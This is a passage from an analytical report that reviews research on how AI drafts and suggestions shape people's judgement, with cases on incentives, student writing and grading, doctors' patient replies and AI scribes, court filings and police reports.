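The task probably left little room for improvement. People can tell genuine reviews from fake ones only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance, and the researchers had chosen reviews on which the AI was wrong half the time. In the formula for when checking is worthwhile, the threat raised *L*, the loss from a mistake, but *d*, the chance of finding the mistake, stayed close to zero.

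Johnson (2025), in *Higher Stakes, Healthier Trust?*, found a similar pattern in a task that people could learn. This appears to be the same experiment as in his *Raising the Stakes*, so the two papers should count as one piece of evidence. People diagnosed 40 invented creatures without AI and then with it. A creature had a bone disease if its simulated X-ray showed at least two of four symptoms. The high-stakes group read that the disease was life-threatening and its treatment invasive and distressing, and could earn a bonus of up to £4.50. The low-stakes group read that the disease was mild and its treatment simple, and could earn up to £1.50. The AI was right about 28 of the 40 creatures.

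The two groups took about the same time when working alone. With the AI's recommendations, the high-stakes group took longer than the low-stakes group but was no more accurate. It was about as likely to accept correct recommendations but significantly more likely to accept wrong ones. Johnson had predicted the opposite, partly because an earlier experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggested that people rely on AI more appropriately when more is at stake.

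The bonus rules make this result more surprising. People who copied every recommendation would have been right 70% of the time, which was enough for part of the low-stakes bonus. The high-stakes bonus started at 75%, so people in that group had to do better than the AI to earn any of it. They had also seen the AI make mistakes during a practice session. Perhaps the higher stakes made them doubt themselves more than they doubted the AI, but the experiment did not test this.

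The analysis included only 52 people, and the groups clearly differed on only one of the four performance measures, overreliance. Both groups rated accurate diagnosis as very important, so the story may not have changed how much people cared.

### Rewarding quality or originality

Most writing has no answer key, so teachers and employers reward things other than correct answers. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) compared bonuses for quality and originality. In two experiments, 200 people wrote a short story and another 400 wrote a 100–125-word pitch for a digital camera. Half of each group could use an OpenAI chatbot, and the other half wrote alone.

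The researchers also randomly assigned the type of bonus. One type rewarded technical quality, judged with a marking scheme, and everyone who met the standard could earn it. Story writers in this group imagined that they were starting a writing course and wanted an A. The other type rewarded originality. Participants in that group competed for a limited number of bonuses and read that they should stand out from thousands of other entries.

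Among people who used the chatbot, pitches written for originality differed more from one another on six of the seven embedding-based measures. The stories mostly showed the same pattern, but the difference was not statistically significant. In both experiments, texts written with AI were generally still more alike than texts written without it, whichever bonus people were trying to earn.

People competing on originality still used the chatbot, but they kept less of its text. In the median pitch written for originality, 67% of the three-word sequences matched the AI's text, compared with 87% in the median pitch written for quality. Some matches will be coincidental, since everyone was describing the same camera, but coincidence is unlikely to explain the 20-point difference. In the story experiment, people competing on originality also spent up to 50% longer writing prompts, but gained little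 from it. The researchers think most of the variety came from people's own edits.

These results fit the prediction that evaluation can push people towards the safest text. The chatbot raised scores for technical quality, so anyone aiming for a good mark had reason to keep its sentences. Those competing on originality scored somewhat lower on quality. However, an LLM assigned these scores, and it may give higher ones to the conventional style of AI text. If so, the real drop in quality was smaller.

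The two bonuses differed in more than what they rewarded. Only one was a competition with few winners, and the instructions for the originality bonus told people to find their own voice. People might have followed that instruction without a bonus. Someone can also make a pitch unusual without thinking harder about what a buyer needs to know, so greater variety doesn't necessarily mean better judgement.

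Most participants felt that the work was their own, including many who kept most of an AI draft. They described the AI as a tool that gave them a starting point, and said they edited its text to "make it more like my voice". Jo and Raghavan base this on comments participants wrote after the task, and did not measure whether feelings of ownership differed between people who kept more of the draft and those who kept less. Still, it suggests that asking Paul whether an appraisal feels like his own would be a poor way to find out how much of it he decided. People with more experience of AI tended to keep more of its text.

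Changing how much people can earn may matter less than changing what they earn it for. Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks*, had 360 participants, mostly students, write about 150 words on what they would create if they could make something with their thoughts. Some had access to ChatGPT and some did not. Independent readers then rated each text's creativity from 1 to 10. The researchers used three ways of paying the writers:

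- Under the piece rate, each writer earned €0.60 per point of their average rating.
- In the tournament, the best-rated writer in a group of four earned €2.40 per point, and the others earned nothing.
- In the lottery, one writer in each group of four received €15 at random, whatever they had written.

How people were paid had limited effects on the ratings and on how they used ChatGPT, even though one method, a lottery, paid nothing extra for a better text. The students may have wanted to write well anyway, or the sums may have been too small to matter, since the piece rate paid only 60 cents per extra point. The study could also have missed modest effects, because each combination of payment and AI access would have had only about 60 people if the groups were evenly split.

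This is compatible with Jo and Raghavan's result. The Venice researchers varied how strongly pay depended on creativity, but they did not pay anyone for any other quality of the writing. Jo and Raghavan changed the goal, which also changed the reason for keeping or discarding the AI's sentences.

### Rewarding speed and volume

For a third of the reviews, Haduong and Smith paid participants the $0.50 bonus only if they gave the right answer within 30 seconds. Participants averaged about 30 seconds without the timer and about 20 with it, so many hurried more than they needed to. Overall accuracy fell slightly. Among people who saw ChatGPT's explanations, both RAIR and RSR fell significantly.

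Together, the two ratios show that these participants became worse at telling good advice from bad, not that they followed all advice more. The researchers say that the participants relied more heavily on the AI, and one did report that "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it." But a lower RAIR means that people whose first answer was wrong accepted correct advice less often.

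None of these experiments paid people for volume. Under the earlier formula, such a reward should work much like a deadline. If Paul's firm judged him by how many appraisals he filed, every minute he spent asking the finance team about Ruth would delay his next appraisal, while an error in her file would not count against him. This is a prediction, and people who care about their work might check anyway.

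The evidence is strongest for rewarding accuracy, but mainly where people can find the mistake and soon learn whether they were right. Jo and Raghavan also cite a 2025 study by Holstein and colleagues in which different incentives substantially reduced overreliance in decision tasks. Paul's director could reward accuracy about the month of the migration, and perhaps about how well Ruth kept the finance team informed, but she could not mark the word "solid" right or wrong. A reward for originality might have led Paul to add something only he knew, such as the weeks Ruth spent training her colleagues, but it might equally have led him to swap "solid" for a more unusual word.

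## What do AI drafts do to the judgement of students and teachers?

Ruth's appraisal was useful once Paul filed it, because his director needed it to set her bonus. Most student essays have no such use. Suppose Amir, who is 17, has to write about whether the printing press caused the Reformation. His history teacher, Helen, set the essay so he would practise choosing evidence and deciding how strongly to state a conclusion. She won't use it to find out the answer. If an AI makes those judgements for him, the essay may well be better, but he will have missed the practice.

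The earlier formula for deciding when a check is worth the time therefore undervalues checks that students make. It counts only the harm from errors that get through. When Amir looks up a doubtful claim, he also learns how to judge doubtful claims, even if this one turns out to be true.

His grade won't necessarily show what he missed, because Helen usually sees only the finished essay. *England's regulator calls for return to in-person exams due to AI* (UA.News, citing The Guardian) describes research by the Office for Students, which regulates English universities, and the charity Advance HE. More than 300 students and staff took part. Some said students finish assignments with AI in a few minutes and get grades similar to those of students who don't use it. These are impressions, not a comparison of actual grades.

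Teachers often suspect AI use but can rarely prove it. In a survey cited in FE News' *AI is Changing Education. Assessment now has to catch up*, 57% of secondary teachers had suspected a pupil of handing in unauthorised AI-assisted work in the previous four weeks. Yet LBC's *Pupils who use AI to complete coursework face 'life-altering' penalties* reports only 100 proven cases of AI plagiarism in England's main school qualifications in summer 2025. The survey presumably included ordinary homework, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

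### Less time on word problems

*Faster Completion, Less Learning*, the largest study of how students' habits have changed, is about mathematics. It uses 3.2 million records from 2015 to 2025 from ALEKS, an online learning platform, for courses from Grade 5 (age 10 or 11) to college algebra.

ALEKS doesn't record whether a student used AI, so the researchers inferred it from the type of problem. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. A graph problem requires the student to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen, which is much harder to do with a chatbot. If students began using AI after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to the time they spent on graph problems.

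The study also used data from a placement test that determines which mathematics course new students at American colleges can take. Some students took the test under supervision and others took it remotely, unsupervised. The table shows how results for word problems changed relative to those for graph problems.

| What the researchers measured | Setting | Change after 11 quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Study time, college | Ordinary study | −26.9% |
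| Study time, high school | Ordinary study | −31.3% |
| Study time, middle school | Ordinary study | −9.0% |
| Study time, Grade 5 | Ordinary study | None detectable |
| Time per question, placement test | Unsupervised | −11.6% |
| Time per question, placement test | Supervised | About zero |
| Odds of a right answer, placement test | Unsupervised | +85% |
| Odds of a right answer, placement test | Supervised | −25% |

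These figures assume that the change grew steadily each quarter, so they are for the end of the period. The average change over the period was smaller.

The 25% fall is in the odds of a correct answer, not the share of correct answers. If 60% of students answered a question correctly before, a 25% fall in the odds would mean that about 53% did so afterwards. The test normally chooses questions to suit each student, so the result is based on 6,698 answers to questions it assigned at random.

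The time difference disappeared when students took the placement test under supervision, but the researchers did not compare supervised and unsupervised study.

### Did studying with AI cause the loss?

There is good evidence that many students used AI. Students did not hurry through word problems under supervision, as they should have if they had simply become faster or less patient. Before ChatGPT, college and high-school students had been getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graph problems, so the later fall in time did not continue an old trend. Students also did better on word problems only when unsupervised, which is hard to explain without AI.

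It is less certain that studying with AI caused the lower scores under supervision. The study times and test results come from different groups of students, so we can't tell whether the students who rushed their practice were the ones who later did badly. The researchers argue that no other explanation they can identify predicts the whole pattern, but two causes together might. If students used AI during the unsupervised tests, that would explain the gain on those tests, while something else, such as weaker reading skills after the pandemic, might have made word problems harder for everyone.

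The size of the loss is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds. The paper discloses that four of its five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

A randomised experiment makes the causal explanation more plausible. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* cites a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Those who could use GPT-4 freely while practising mathematics did 48% better than the control group during practice, but 17% worse in an exam without it. The trial lasted one semester, so it shows that AI can cause such a loss, but not how large the loss is among the millions of students who choose for themselves when to use AI.

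Most word problems have one right answer, so they require fewer judgement calls than Amir's essay. But the student still has to decide how to turn a story into an equation, and a student who pastes the problem into a chatbot hands over that decision along with the arithmetic.

### Where students use AI in their writing

Students writing an essay have many more chances to hand part of the work to AI. *Co-Writing with AI* (Bodei, Brumby and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 students at British universities about five stages of academic writing. On average, they used AI at 2.4 of the stages. 9% used it at all five, and 9% used it at none.

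The researchers called a use shallow if the student typically accepted the AI's output with little evaluation, and deep if the student questioned, revised or selected from it. The last two columns of the table give the most common shallow use and the most common deep use among students who used AI at each stage.

| Stage | Students using AI | Most common shallow use | Most common deep use |
|---|---|---|---|
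| Finding ideas | 55% | Getting a general explanation of the topic (54%) | Comparing or refining ideas (38%) |
| Finding sources | 41% | Getting articles summarised (61%) | Asking for information, then checking the sources (38%) |
| Planning | 46% | Asking for an outline (54%) | Ordering or reorganising points (46%) |
| Drafting | 44% | Rephrasing awkward sentences (41%) | Asking for improvements to a rough paragraph and choosing among them (49%) |
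| Reviewing | 43% | Checking grammar and spelling (75%) | Finding unclear passages (43%) |

Shallow use of AI doesn't necessarily hand over much judgement. If Amir pastes in an AI's spelling corrections without looking at them, he has barely engaged with the AI but has also delegated very little, provided it changed only the spelling. If he discusses his argument with it for an hour and adopts its assessment of which evidence is strongest, he has engaged deeply and may have delegated the most important decision in the essay. Taking an outline from the AI is probably the riskiest common shallow use, because it settles what the essay will cover before he has thought about it.

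The survey also compared trust in AI between students who used it at a given stage and those who did not. Students who used it to find ideas rated their trust at 3.31 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.51 for those who did not. For drafting, the figures were 3.29 and 2.68. Trust did not differ significantly at the other three stages.

Students also rated how AI affects their feeling of owning the text, where 3 means no effect. Those who used it for ideas, drafting or reviewing mostly felt no loss of ownership and gave ratings of about 3. Those who did not use it expected AI to weaken their ownership and gave ratings between 2.3 and 2.6, though some of them were guessing. Students who didn't use AI for drafting or reviewing also attached more importance to their identity as authors.

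These differences don't show that trust leads students to use AI, since using it might also build trust. The researchers made 55 comparisons, of which two or three would probably have reached significance by chance. However, the differences in trust and ownership at the ideas stage are too large for chance to be a likely explanation. The survey also relied on students to report their own AI use. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* cites a study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those who showed clear signs of AI use denied it.

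Bodei and colleagues then interviewed 12 postgraduates whose course had trained them to use AI and allowed it as an aid. The students differed on which stages of their work they would use it for. Some avoided AI while finding ideas and planning, because they saw those stages as where they worked out their argument, and used it later to polish their prose. Others used it freely at the start to explore a subject, then wrote alone. One of them would let AI summarise but not analyse, because "that part has to be mine". A few used it throughout to keep the work moving.

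One student in the first group said that someone who starts with nothing is easily influenced by the AI's first suggestion and ends up with a banal topic. This is a concern about anchoring, and it fits the timed essay experiment, in which extra time did little to help people who had started with a chatbot. But Bodei and colleagues did not grade the students' essays or test what they had learned, so we don't know which way of working was best.

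### Help for less experienced writers

For some students, the alternative to AI help is a poor essay or none at all. One postgraduate, who had studied only science before university and had little practice with long texts, used AI to make sentences clearer and cut the word count. Another, without a science background, used it to understand dense papers. A third needed to see something on the page before they could continue.

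Bodei and colleagues also cite an experiment by Dhillon and colleagues in which more AI support made writing less mentally demanding and improved its quality, but lowered people's motivation and sense of authorship. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the student is supposed to learn. Help with Amir's English may let Helen better see how he weighs historical evidence, but if she is teaching him to write clearly, the same help does the exercise for him.

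In the survey, AI users and non-users were about equally confident in their academic writing at every stage. This gives no reason to assume that only weak writers turn to AI, though the survey did not test skill.

AI can also comment on a draft while the student still has time to change it. If Helen has 30 essays to mark, Amir may get her comments after he has moved on to another subject. Among students who used AI for reviewing, 36% asked it for a general evaluation of their work. But fast feedback is useful only if it is critical enough, and one of the postgraduates complained that the AI "just tells you everything is fine".

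### When the AI suggests a grade

Helen faces a similar problem when she marks. Suppose she would give Amir's essay 58 out of 100 on her own, but an AI suggests 68 and she enters 64. She has moved six of the ten marks towards the suggestion, so her weight of advice is 0.6.

If a B starts at 60, Amir gets a B instead of a C, and Helen had to move only two marks to change his grade. The same six-mark rise would not change the grade of a student she would have given 61, so the average shift in marks does not show how many grades have changed.

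Now suppose that the AI is 10 marks too generous to everyone and that Helen always goes six-tenths of the way. Every mark in her class rises by six:

| Helen's mark without AI | Students | Grade without AI | Grade with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or more | 12 | B or better | B or better |
| 54 to 59 | 9 | C | B |
| Below 54 | 9 | C or lower | Still below B |

The share of students with at least a B rises from 40% to 70%. The students' order doesn't change, so a colleague who checked only Helen's ranking of the essays would find nothing wrong. Students in another class lose out, because their teacher marks without AI and a 58 there isn't raised.

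If the AI gives only certain essays marks that are too high, it can also change how the essays rank. Suppose it gives 68 to a fluent essay and 58 to a plainly written one, and Helen thinks both deserve 58. If she moved towards the AI's marks by the same proportion, she would give the fluent essay 64 and the plain one 58.

If Helen sees the suggested mark of 64 before she reads the essay, she may believe she arrived at it herself. But 64 could be fairer than the mark she would have given alone. Human markers disagree with one another, and if Helen is unusually strict, a suggestion from a well-calibrated system would correct for that.

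### How far off a suggestion can be

AI markers are often badly calibrated. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay scoring, reports that two models whose scores correlated equally well with human scores still differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays, or about 22 marks on Helen's scale. Correlation measures only whether scores rise and fall together, so it can be high even when one marker is far more generous than another.

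Averaging several scores from the same AI made its score more stable but no more accurate. Correcting the AI's scores against human marks worked better, and a sample of 30 to 100 essays was enough to get most of the benefit. The correction may not last, because a newer version of the same model shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale. If Helen learned in autumn to take 10 marks off every suggestion, she could be marking too harshly by spring.

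The direction of the error can also depend on the exam. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), two Gemini models were stricter than the human graders on 9th-grade essays but not on 12th-grade ones. On the 12th-grade essays, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 4.68 points more than the humans, out of 27. That is about a sixth of the scale, although the paper calls the biases relatively small. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) likewise concludes that agreement between machine and human markers is specific to the model, the prompt and the institution, so a school can't rely on a good result from somewhere else.

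The audit and the school-leaving study compared AI scores with scores that people gave separately. They show how wrong a suggested grade can be, but not how far teachers would follow it or how much time it would save them. Neither varied teachers' workload, so they can't show whether Helen would follow the AI more with 90 essays to mark than with 30.

The closest comparison may be the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, who also judged each case on a numerical scale. They gave the AI's estimate about half the weight, and only slightly more under a countdown. If Helen did the same, she would give Amir about 63 with or without the countdown, so the suggestion would matter much more than the time pressure. But an experiment on pathologists estimating cells is weak evidence about how teachers read essays, and a tired teacher late in the evening might behave differently from someone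 with 10 seconds per image.

Researchers could test this directly by adapting the experiment with opposite drafts. They could randomly raise or lower the suggested grades, and give some teachers three times as many essays to mark in the same period. They could then measure the effects of wrong suggestions and workload, as well as the time saved.

Suggested grades may also replace some of the thinking that makes marking consistent. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) describes how human graders test their standards on sample answers, revise the marking scheme when students answer in unexpected ways, and compare borderline cases. Simple AI graders often judge each answer separately. If Helen approves their suggestions one at a time, she may never make those comparisons.

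### What the regulator allows

Ofqual, which regulates qualifications in England, told exam boards in September 2023 that they may not use AI as the only marker of students' work. Ofqual (2024) said in its policy paper on AI that this was because its rules require human judgement in marking decisions and because AI marking could be biased, inaccurate or hard to explain. Ofqual accepted that AI might complement human marking and help check its quality.

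Ofqual (2026) repeated this position in January, describing AI as promising for quality assurance and training markers but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". It updated the policy paper in July, but its regulatory approach remains the same, according to its notice reprinted in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

According to Head Topics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots*, guidance from the Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents exam boards, lets teachers use tools such as ChatGPT to help mark coursework. AI must never be the sole or primary marker, and a human expert must oversee the result. A critic at a London school objected that teachers had received no training for this and that nobody had shown that general chatbots mark fairly.

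Helen's 64 shows how hard such a rule is to apply. She read the essay and chose the mark, so the AI was not the sole marker. But with a weight of advice of 0.6, the AI's figure counted for more than her own, so the AI was arguably the primary marker. Nobody could settle the question without knowing that she would have given 58 on her own.

NCFE, which awards vocational qualifications, tells assessors to review every submission in full and check the AI's output for errors and bias. It acknowledges that this may reduce the time saved. The rule would stop Helen from approving grades for essays she hasn't read, but she could read all of Amir's essay and still be drawn towards 68.

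Using AI for quality assurance avoids much of this problem if the human marks first. Helen could enter 58 before an AI scored the essay, and the 10-mark gap could prompt a colleague to read it without seeing either mark. Helen's own judgement would be on record, and the AI would directly affect only which essays got a second reading. She would still have to mark every essay herself, so the school would gain a better check on her marking but save her little time.

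## What happens when professionals work from AI drafts?

If Amir hands in an AI's argument, the loss is mostly his own, but a patient may act on a doctor's AI-drafted reply the same evening. The best evidence on how professionals use AI drafts also comes from medicine. Some American hospitals use software that drafts replies to patients' messages and logs what staff do with the drafts. Researchers have tested whether doctors notice errors in such drafts. Doctors missed most of the errors in the main test, though in everyday use they ignored most of the drafts.

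### Four faulty replies

For *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies in a simulated inbox. Four drafts contained significant errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

- One misspelled the name of a drug.
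- One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One gave general advice about stomach viruses when a child had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the average doctor missed the errors in about two thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Between seven and nine doctors sent each faulty draft without changing a word, so at least four others edited each one but left the error in, as Paul did when he corrected a month and kept "solid". Edits to a draft are therefore poor evidence that somebody checked it.

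Only five doctors noticed the problem with the reply about the child. The advice about stomach viruses may have been sound in itself. To see that it was dangerous, a doctor had to work out from the parent's message what was wrong with the child, not just check the draft for mistakes.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary how many drafts were faulty or how much time the doctors had. Every doctor worked from drafts, so we don't know how many would have missed the child's condition without them, and therefore how many relied too much on the AI. The misspelled drug name is different because the draft introduced that mistake.

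In a survey after the task, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use.

### When the draft changes the advice

An AI draft can change what a doctor tells a patient even when it has no obvious error. In *The effect of using a large language model*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) had six cancer specialists answer questions from imaginary patients, first on their own and then by editing replies from GPT-4. The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, while the drafts averaged 169 words before editing and 160 after.

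The edited replies covered much the same content as the drafts and differed clearly from what the doctors had written alone. Compared with the doctors' own replies, GPT-4's drafts more often included an explanation of the condition, self-care advice and instructions for what to do if things got worse. They less often included a request to come in for an examination or a description of what the doctor would do next. Agreement between the doctors, measured by Cohen's kappa, also rose from 0.10 when they wrote alone to 0.52 when they edited drafts. On this scale, 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

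People who edit the same text will end up with similar texts. More consistent advice is an improvement if the draft is right, but some drafts were wrong. In 11 of 156 assessments, the doctors judged that the draft could cause severe harm if left unedited, and in one that it could cause death. Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was or did not make the urgency clear.

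Chen and colleagues conclude that doctors may have adopted GPT-4's assessment instead of using the model to phrase their own. But the task instructions could explain part of the result. The researchers asked the doctors to make each draft clinically acceptable, which is a lower standard than making it say what they would have said. A doctor who would have written one sentence may see no reason to delete five harmless ones. That explains the extra length and health education better than it explains why advice to come in was missing.

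Doctors may also edit a lot without improving the advice. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), doctors supervised an AI that interviewed simulated patients and drafted notes and messages. They accepted the patient messages, edited or unedited, in 93.3% of scenarios. They often revised the notes, mainly to shorten them. An independent panel found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care after the edits.

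### The same time, with less effort

Three health systems have published logs of how staff used AI drafts in their real inboxes. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) follows staff at Stanford for five weeks. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) compares 52 volunteers at UC San Diego with 70 colleagues who had no drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) covers a large system in New York.

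| Health system | Staff | Drafts used | Time | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 162 | 20% | No significant change | Reported task load fell from 61 to 47 out of 100 |
| UC San Diego | 122 | Not given | Reading took 21.8% longer; writing did not change significantly | Replies were 17.9% longer |
| New York | 75 | 19.4% | Messages took 6.76% less time to turn around | The AI also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered |

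Drafts may have saved time in the Stanford study when staff used them, but staff started only about one reply in nine from a draft. A quarter of the messages had no draft, and staff usually chose a blank reply even when a draft was available. If each draft they used had saved half a minute, the average time across all replies would have fallen by only three to five seconds, too little for the study to detect.

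An AI draft might not save time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary detail can leave doctors with more to edit. In *Editing with AI* (2025), one doctor described "a maze of information in the AI answers", and another complained that the AI turns a short answer into a long one.

The fall in reported mental effort at Stanford is large given how seldom staff used the drafts. It comes from 73 staff who completed surveys before and after the trial, with no comparison group, so enthusiasm for a new tool or a quieter summer could explain some of it. The drafts may still have reduced mental effort, because even a draft that a doctor rejects might make it easier to start writing.

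If people feel less strain but spend as long on replies, they may be typing less and reading more carefully, or they may equally be skimming the draft and spending the time on personal touches. The San Diego logs offer a small clue, since typical reading time before starting a reply rose by about five seconds, from 26 to 31. One draft that Tai-Seale and colleagues reprint has 103 words, which would take most people about 25 seconds to read. Five seconds is enough to decide whether a draft looks usable, but not to check it. A doctor who chose the draft could still have checked it afterwards, because the logs count all the time after that choice as writing time.

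The reprinted examples show that some doctors reviewed drafts carefully. One draft suggested that a patient with elbow pain might need an X-ray. The doctor kept the opening sentence, deleted the rest, and explained that an X-ray would probably show little without a fall or a blow and that an examination should come first. But the researchers chose these examples as illustrations, and the logs don't record how many errors doctors caught. Biro and colleagues counted errors but did not test the effect of time, so the two kinds of study can't be combined to show how much the time available affects checking.

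### Notes of a consultation

AI scribes, a newer and more widely used kind of drafting tool, record a conversation between doctor and patient and turn it into a clinical note, which the doctor edits and signs. There is better evidence that they save some time. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes or to neither. According to HealthDay's *AI-Based Ambient Scribes May Reduce Physician Documentation Time, Burnout*, doctors with one scribe spent 9.5% less time on notes than the control group, while those with the other showed no significant change.

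Both groups of scribe users reported less mental strain than the control group, by the equivalent of 8 to 10 points out of 100. The trial was randomised, so it gives firmer evidence of relief than the Stanford surveys, although doctors knew whether they had a scribe. Scribe users also reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally".

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) counted such errors at UC Davis. Doctors there rated 356 drafts from their own consultations and judged how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it.

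| Error in the draft | Notes affected | Notes where it posed a serious risk |
|---|---|---|
| Left out something the doctor would have included | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Invented something nobody had discussed | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Misreported something from the conversation | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Biased wording or selection | 1.1% | 0.6% |

5.3% of the drafts contained an error that posed a serious risk. In one, the AI had added an instruction to start taking aspirin for ankle pain. Another left out the weight loss and fatigue the patient had mentioned.

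In a separate set of 960 notes, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. Taylor and colleagues did not link the ratings to the edits, so the rate at which dangerous errors survive review remains unknown. Combining the two sets of figures would suggest that about one note in 125 went into a patient's record with a serious error and no edits, but this estimate is unreliable because doctors are presumably more likely to edit a faulty note than a sound one. An edited note may also keep its worst mistake.

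The error rate also depends heavily on what counts as an error. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations. AI systems proposed 13,678 possible errors in the 565 resulting notes, and 618 remained after the researchers filtered for importance and had two other AI models try to refute each one. Between 28% and 97% of sampled notes contained a verified failure, depending on how strict a standard the researchers applied. Human checks of small samples mostly confirmed the findings. But these were errors in drafts, which a doctor might have corrected before signing.

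What doctors correct most often is clinical fact. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 713 edits from 200 notes at UC Irvine:

- 40.0% of the edits concerned tests, procedures or other orders.
- 30.3% concerned symptoms.
- 27.3% concerned medication.
- 25.9% concerned diagnoses.
- 4.1% changed how certain a statement sounded, for instance from "due to" to "likely due to".

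Some edits fall into several of these groups. Doctors may seldom adjust certainty because the drafts usually get it right, or because an overconfident phrase is easier to overlook than a wrong dose. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and it included only notes that somebody had edited. But the doctors clearly did more than tidy the language. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) similarly found that only 4 of 207 clinicians habitually left drafts almost unchanged.

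Omissions are harder to catch. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which doctors who reviewed notes without the source document caught only about a quarter to a third of planted omissions. A doctor who has just seen the patient can check the note against her own memory, so she should do better. That advantage may be smaller by the end of a long clinic, after 20 similar conversations.

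Human checking can work well, though. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that it reduced clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition makes conspicuous mistakes, such as a word that doesn't fit its sentence, whereas text made up by a modern AI scribe usually reads smoothly.

### Invented cases in court

Ibrahim and colleagues mention a brief with six invented citations, which was filed in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. One lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had used ChatGPT for the research, and another, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without reading the cases it cited. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He accepted that lawyers may use AI but held them responsible for the accuracy of what they file. He also objected that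 they had stood by the invented cases after the court questioned them.

Judges' own offices have made similar mistakes. In October 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley published letters from two federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, who had withdrawn faulty orders that summer. An intern had used ChatGPT in one office, and a law clerk had used the AI search engine Perplexity in the other. Both judges said that a draft had reached the public record before going through the office's usual review. These cases do not show that reviewers overlooked the errors, because the review had not taken place.

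Such incidents show that professional safeguards can fail, but not how often. Calculating a failure rate would require the number of filings that lawyers prepared with AI, which nobody has counted. A thousand known incidents would mean a failure rate of 1% if there had been 100,000 such filings, and 0.01% if there had been 10 million. The count of known incidents is also incomplete, particularly for errors that are hard to detect. An opposing lawyer can discover an invented case by searching for it and not finding it, while a one-sided summary of a real case may go unnoticed. Public lists of AI errors in court are therefore weak evidence about the judgement calls that AI drafts contain.

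### Police reports and the first draft

A police report is usually harder to check than a citation, because much of it describes events that few people saw. Software such as Axon's Draft One turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report for the officer to complete and sign. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that Draft One did not keep the original draft. If a defence lawyer later asks whether the officer or the software chose the word "aggressive", the answer can't be found from the final report alone, and the officer may not remember.

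California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, requires police agencies to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the final report. The report must disclose that an officer used AI, and the officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed it and that the facts are true.

A court that has both the draft and the final report can see what the officer changed, but not how carefully the officer read the draft. Someone has to watch the recording to find what the draft left out. Still, the rule preserves evidence that would otherwise be lost, and researchers could use it to calculate rates, such as how often officers add a fact the draft omitted.

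Faster paperwork is the main selling point of AI drafting software. In *No Man's Hand*, Adams and colleagues (2024) report a randomised trial at a New Hampshire police department in which officers with AI drafts did not finish their reports any faster. The trial measured speed, so it does not show whether the reports were more accurate.

### Confidence and critical thinking in office work

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) surveyed 319 people who use AI at work and collected 936 examples of tasks they had used it for. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking on a task, and people who were more confident in their own ability reported more. Participants also said their thinking had shifted from gathering information and solving problems towards checking the AI's output and fitting it into their work.

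Some professionals said they lacked time to check AI drafts. One salesperson said a daily quota left little time to think about what the AI produced.

The survey can't prove that AI weakens thinking, though news reports often present it that way, because it measured what people remembered and chose to report. Someone who trusts AI with a routine email may think less about the email because it needs less thought. Confidence in AI could also reduce thinking, but the survey shows only a correlation, like the one between trust and faulty answers in Shaw and Nave's puzzles.

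### Thirteen scientists and one draft

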